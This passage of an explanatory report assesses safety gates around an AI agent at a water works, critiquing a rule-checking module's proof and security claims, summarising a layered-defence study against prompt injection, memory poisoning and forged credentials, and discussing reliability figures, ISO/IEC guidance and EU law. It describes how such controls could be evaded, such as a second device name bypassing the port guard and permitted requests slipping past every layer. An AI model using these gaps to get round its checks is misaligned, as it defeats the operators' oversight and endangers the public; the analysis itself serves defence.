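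The proof is useful because it does not depend on the AI's intelligence, so if the premises hold, a more intelligent AI gains no advantage. But its conclusion restates the premise about rules, with the running program substituted for rectify. It therefore shows that the equipment is safe if the rules are, without showing that the rules are safe. The proof also assumes that the state s is known, so a false flow reading could make a harmful dose count as acceptable. It considers only one signed rule file, so it does not rule out the use of an older one. The prototype handles that separately by checking version numbers.

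The claim about unlimited intelligence goes further than this. The proof assumes the system has no flaws, even though the imagined AI could find any that existed. In the prototype, the module runs on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code, and trusted boot checks that code only when it loads.

The short piece of code that guards the port to the equipment appears to have a gap. It stops other programs from opening the port by comparing the port's file name with one fixed name. On Linux, a program with administrator rights can usually create a second name for the same device, which the comparison would miss. An attacker would first have to get a program running on the controller, but Wang and colleagues state that the code works even against programs with administrator rights.

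The claim about cryptography is also too strong. Wang and colleagues write that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. They calculate that trying every 256-bit key would take 8 billion computers with 128 cores each about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. That calculation holds for guessing, but the signature algorithms they name, RSA-3072, ECDSA and Ed25519, depend on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and much faster methods than guessing already exist. In September 2026, people factored an 896-bit number without trying every key. Anthropic's models found new attacks on other schemes the same year, and an AI of unlimited intelligence would be more likely than anyone else to find more.

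Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection about rules. They reply that whether the rules are complete is not a technical question, and that they aim only to stop an AI from getting around the rules people have chosen. Expert bodies would write the rules, which need to cover only present and near-future risks because the signers can update them. Many rules are also easy to state, such as a maximum steering angle that depends on a car's speed.

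This is a fair answer for a steering angle or a dose range. It is much weaker against the adversary they chose, which would look for a harmful combination of permitted commands that no expert had foreseen, such as the open bypass at 6 mg/L. An update would come after the first harm, which they warn could be irreversible.

Wang and colleagues respond to the objection about software faults by saying that the module is small and deterministic, so engineers can verify it fully. They add that rule engines such as NASA's CLIPS have been used for years and that trusted boot is a mature technology. The argument from smallness is sound, and the water works relies on it too, but it applies less well to a general-purpose rule engine or to the interpreter meant to translate near-natural language rules into formal ones. Years of ordinary use are also weak evidence against flaws that only an attacker would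 look for. Wang and colleagues partly concede the objection by listing a formal analysis of everything the module depends on as future work.

The experiments don't test the broad safety claim. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, planned routes on grid maps, making ten attempts on each of ten maps per size. It succeeded in 90 percent of attempts on 3×3 maps, 70 percent on 5×5 and 10 percent on 7×7. When the module refused illegal moves and let it try again, the model succeeded every time. The model's task was to reach its destination, not to defeat the module. In other tests, the controller refused to load altered files and blocked another program from opening the port under its usual name.

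### Which layer stops which attack

A system with several protective layers can pass its tests even if one layer provides nearly all the protection. Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* by adding layers one at a time to a checker for agents in office-type software. The checker allows an agent's proposed action only if four conditions hold: the request has a valid signed credential, it satisfies fixed policy rules, its risk score is at most 75 out of 100, and the computer that will carry it out passes *attestation*, a check that its software is unaltered.

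The test used 2,000 artificial requests, including 1,093 attacks of eight kinds and 555 legitimate requests that the checker should allow. The figures in the table are the numbers of attacks blocked. A "tenant" is one customer of a shared system, and the tenant rule keeps each customer's agents away from other customers' data.

| Attack | Requests | Role rules only | Tenant rule added | Full policy and risk score added | Credential or attestation check added |
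|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 206 | 105 | 105 | 110 | 110 |
| Misuse of tools | 192 | 150 | 150 | 152 | 152 |
| Use of tools outside the agent's role | 151 | 151 | 151 | 151 | 151 |
| Data theft | 130 | 117 | 117 | 117 | 117 |
| False entries in the agent's memory | 145 | 52 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
| Forged or transferred credentials | 101 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 101 |
| Access to another tenant's data | 91 | 38 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
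| Conflicting policy rules | 77 | 32 | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| **All attacks** | 1,093 | 737 | 790 | 815 | 823 |
| **Legitimate requests refused** | 555 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 26 |

The largest gain came from the tenant rule, a single comparison that an ordinary access list can make. The nearest equivalent at the water works is the check that a record or command carries the gate's own serial number. The rest of the policy and the risk score stopped 25 more attacks but also wrongly refused 26 legitimate requests. Across ten sets of requests, they raised the share of blocked attacks by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

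The cryptographic checks stopped only eight more attacks, but no other layer could have caught those eight, because everything else about the requests looked legitimate. The credential and attestation checks both stopped the same eight only because every request with a bad credential also came with altered software. When Ali and colleagues separated the two faults, 92 faulty requests across the ten sets got past the policy. The credential check caught 61, the attestation check caught 58, and together they caught all 92.

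The prototype only imitated isolation within a single program, with no real barrier, so the results can't show how well a separate device would contain a hijacked agent. The credential check would also have accepted an exact copy of an earlier request.

The small share credited to cryptography depends on the mix of attacks, and Ali and colleagues chose both the attacks and the rules. A set with more forged credentials would have made signatures look more valuable. The 270 attacks that got past every layer are more informative. Each was a request for a permitted tool, in the right tenant, at a permitted level of data access, much like the request for 13 mg/L in the forged memo. With only the policy and risk score in place, lowering the risk threshold from 75 to 60 stopped 92 more attacks but also refused 77 more legitimate requests.

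A second test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents. Ali and colleagues checked its recorded actions against two rules: an action's destination must appear in the user's request or the organisation's directory, and a risky action needs a matching word in the request. The rules blocked 523 of 588 attacks that would have changed something, and left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. One attack that got through sent a malicious link to a genuine colleague, so the destination was allowed and only the content was harmful. Neither test used a live model, so the results measure how the checker performs but not how agents respond to it.

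### How much risk reduction to credit

The assessor also has to quantify how reliable the protection is. Functional-safety standards offer two scales for this, one for equipment that rarely has to act and one for equipment that acts often.

| Function | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control system | 1 in 10 at best | 10 at most | 10⁻⁵ at best |
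| Integrity level 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Integrity level 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Integrity level 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Integrity level 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

IEC 61508 uses the chance of failing when needed for functions that have to act no more than once a year, which should include the trip at the water works. It uses the hourly failure rate for functions that have to act more often, as the gate would if the agent sent harmful commands every day.

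Suppose a badly instructed agent asks twice a day, or 730 times a year, for a dose that would cause a trip. If we credit the gate with stopping nine in ten of these commands, 73 reach the equipment each year. If the trip fails once in 100 demands, the result is 0.73 overdoses a year, which no utility would accept.

But the gate works until something breaks, and then it may pass everything, rather than failing on one command in ten at random. At 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, it breaks 10⁻⁵ × 8,760 = 0.088 times a year, or about once in 11 years. The next harmful command arrives within about half a day, the trip shuts off the caustic soda, and technicians find the fault. The trip therefore has to act 0.088 times a year, and the expected rate of overdoses is 0.00088 a year, or one in about 1,100 years.

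The same reasoning applies to maintenance. A yearly test is valuable for the trip, which might otherwise stay broken unnoticed until somebody needed it. The test is much less useful for the gate, because a harmful command would probably expose a fault long before the next test.

To be 95 percent confident that the gate has a dangerous failure less than once every 100,000 hours, the utility needs about 300,000 hours without one. A single gate would take 34 years to accumulate those hours, and all forty together would take ten months. Demonstrating the least strict failure rate in level 2 requires ten times as many hours, which would take forty gates over eight years.

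These figures cover only random failures, such as a component wearing out. The error in the cumulative limit would be in all forty gates from the first day, and an intruder would choose when to attack. The standards call faults that follow from the design *systematic* and address them mainly through requirements for development, review and testing. The assessor should therefore ask for both the hourly failure rate and the proof of the logic.

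### Standards for AI near safety functions

Those standards predate AI agents. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), as guidance on combining AI with functional safety. The report notes that some existing safety standards forbid AI outright, and it offers a classification for deciding when AI might be acceptable. India adopted the identical text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

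The classification assigns a class for how well engineers can verify the technology and a level for how the plant uses it. Existing safety standards suffice for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. A large language model probably belongs in Class III. At levels A and B, the AI is part of a safety function or helps to develop one. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. At level D, separation and control of the AI's behaviour prevent any effect on the safety function.

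According to the report, there is no known adequate method for Class III technology at levels A to C, but ordinary safety engineering is enough at level D. Without a gate, the agent at the water works is at level C, since its commands can cause trips. With a working gate, the utility can argue for level D. The assessor's evidence on alternate paths and refused commands could therefore determine whether the utility has any recognised way to justify using the agent.

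The report also describes a non-AI supervisor that keeps an AI system within safe limits, and warns that simple limits on output can be too restrictive. For processes that respond slowly to commands, it recommends methods such as barrier functions. The water works can still justify its fixed dose range, because any dose in that range is safe to hold indefinitely.

The technical report gives only guidance, but its planned successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, Part 1 will include requirements for using non-AI safety functions to protect a system that contains AI, as the water works does. The listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.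 For now, an assessor can compare the water works with the guidance but can't certify it against the new requirements.

### European law

In the European Union, judging the safety claim depends partly on whether the agent counts as a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote the AI Act's definition of that term. An AI system qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used solely for performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience and has no bearing on safety.

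The agent at the water works optimises costs, but without a gate its failure could send 30 mg/L to the pump. The definition doesn't settle whether to judge that failure with or without the other protections in place, so a utility would be unwise to assume that the gate exempts its agent from the rules. The gate is a plain program with fixed rules, so it should not count as an AI system.

The same regulation postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing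 the agent's language model might well count as a significant change.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has a separate timetable and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. According to a European Parliament summary, an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. Machines with such systems built in need the same assessment.

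The regulation does not explicitly define "self-evolving" in technical terms, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out, and the term may cover more than engineers expect. The clearest case is a system that keeps learning at the plant. It is less clear whether the term covers a model that was trained at the factory and no longer changes. A manufacturer can avoid the question by leaving machine learning out of the safety function, as the water works does with its gate and trip.

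The 2026 regulation also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main procedure. According to EUROGIP, a French body that follows European workplace safety rules, manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Independent bodies may therefore have to assess self-evolving safety components without those requirements for up to a year and a half.
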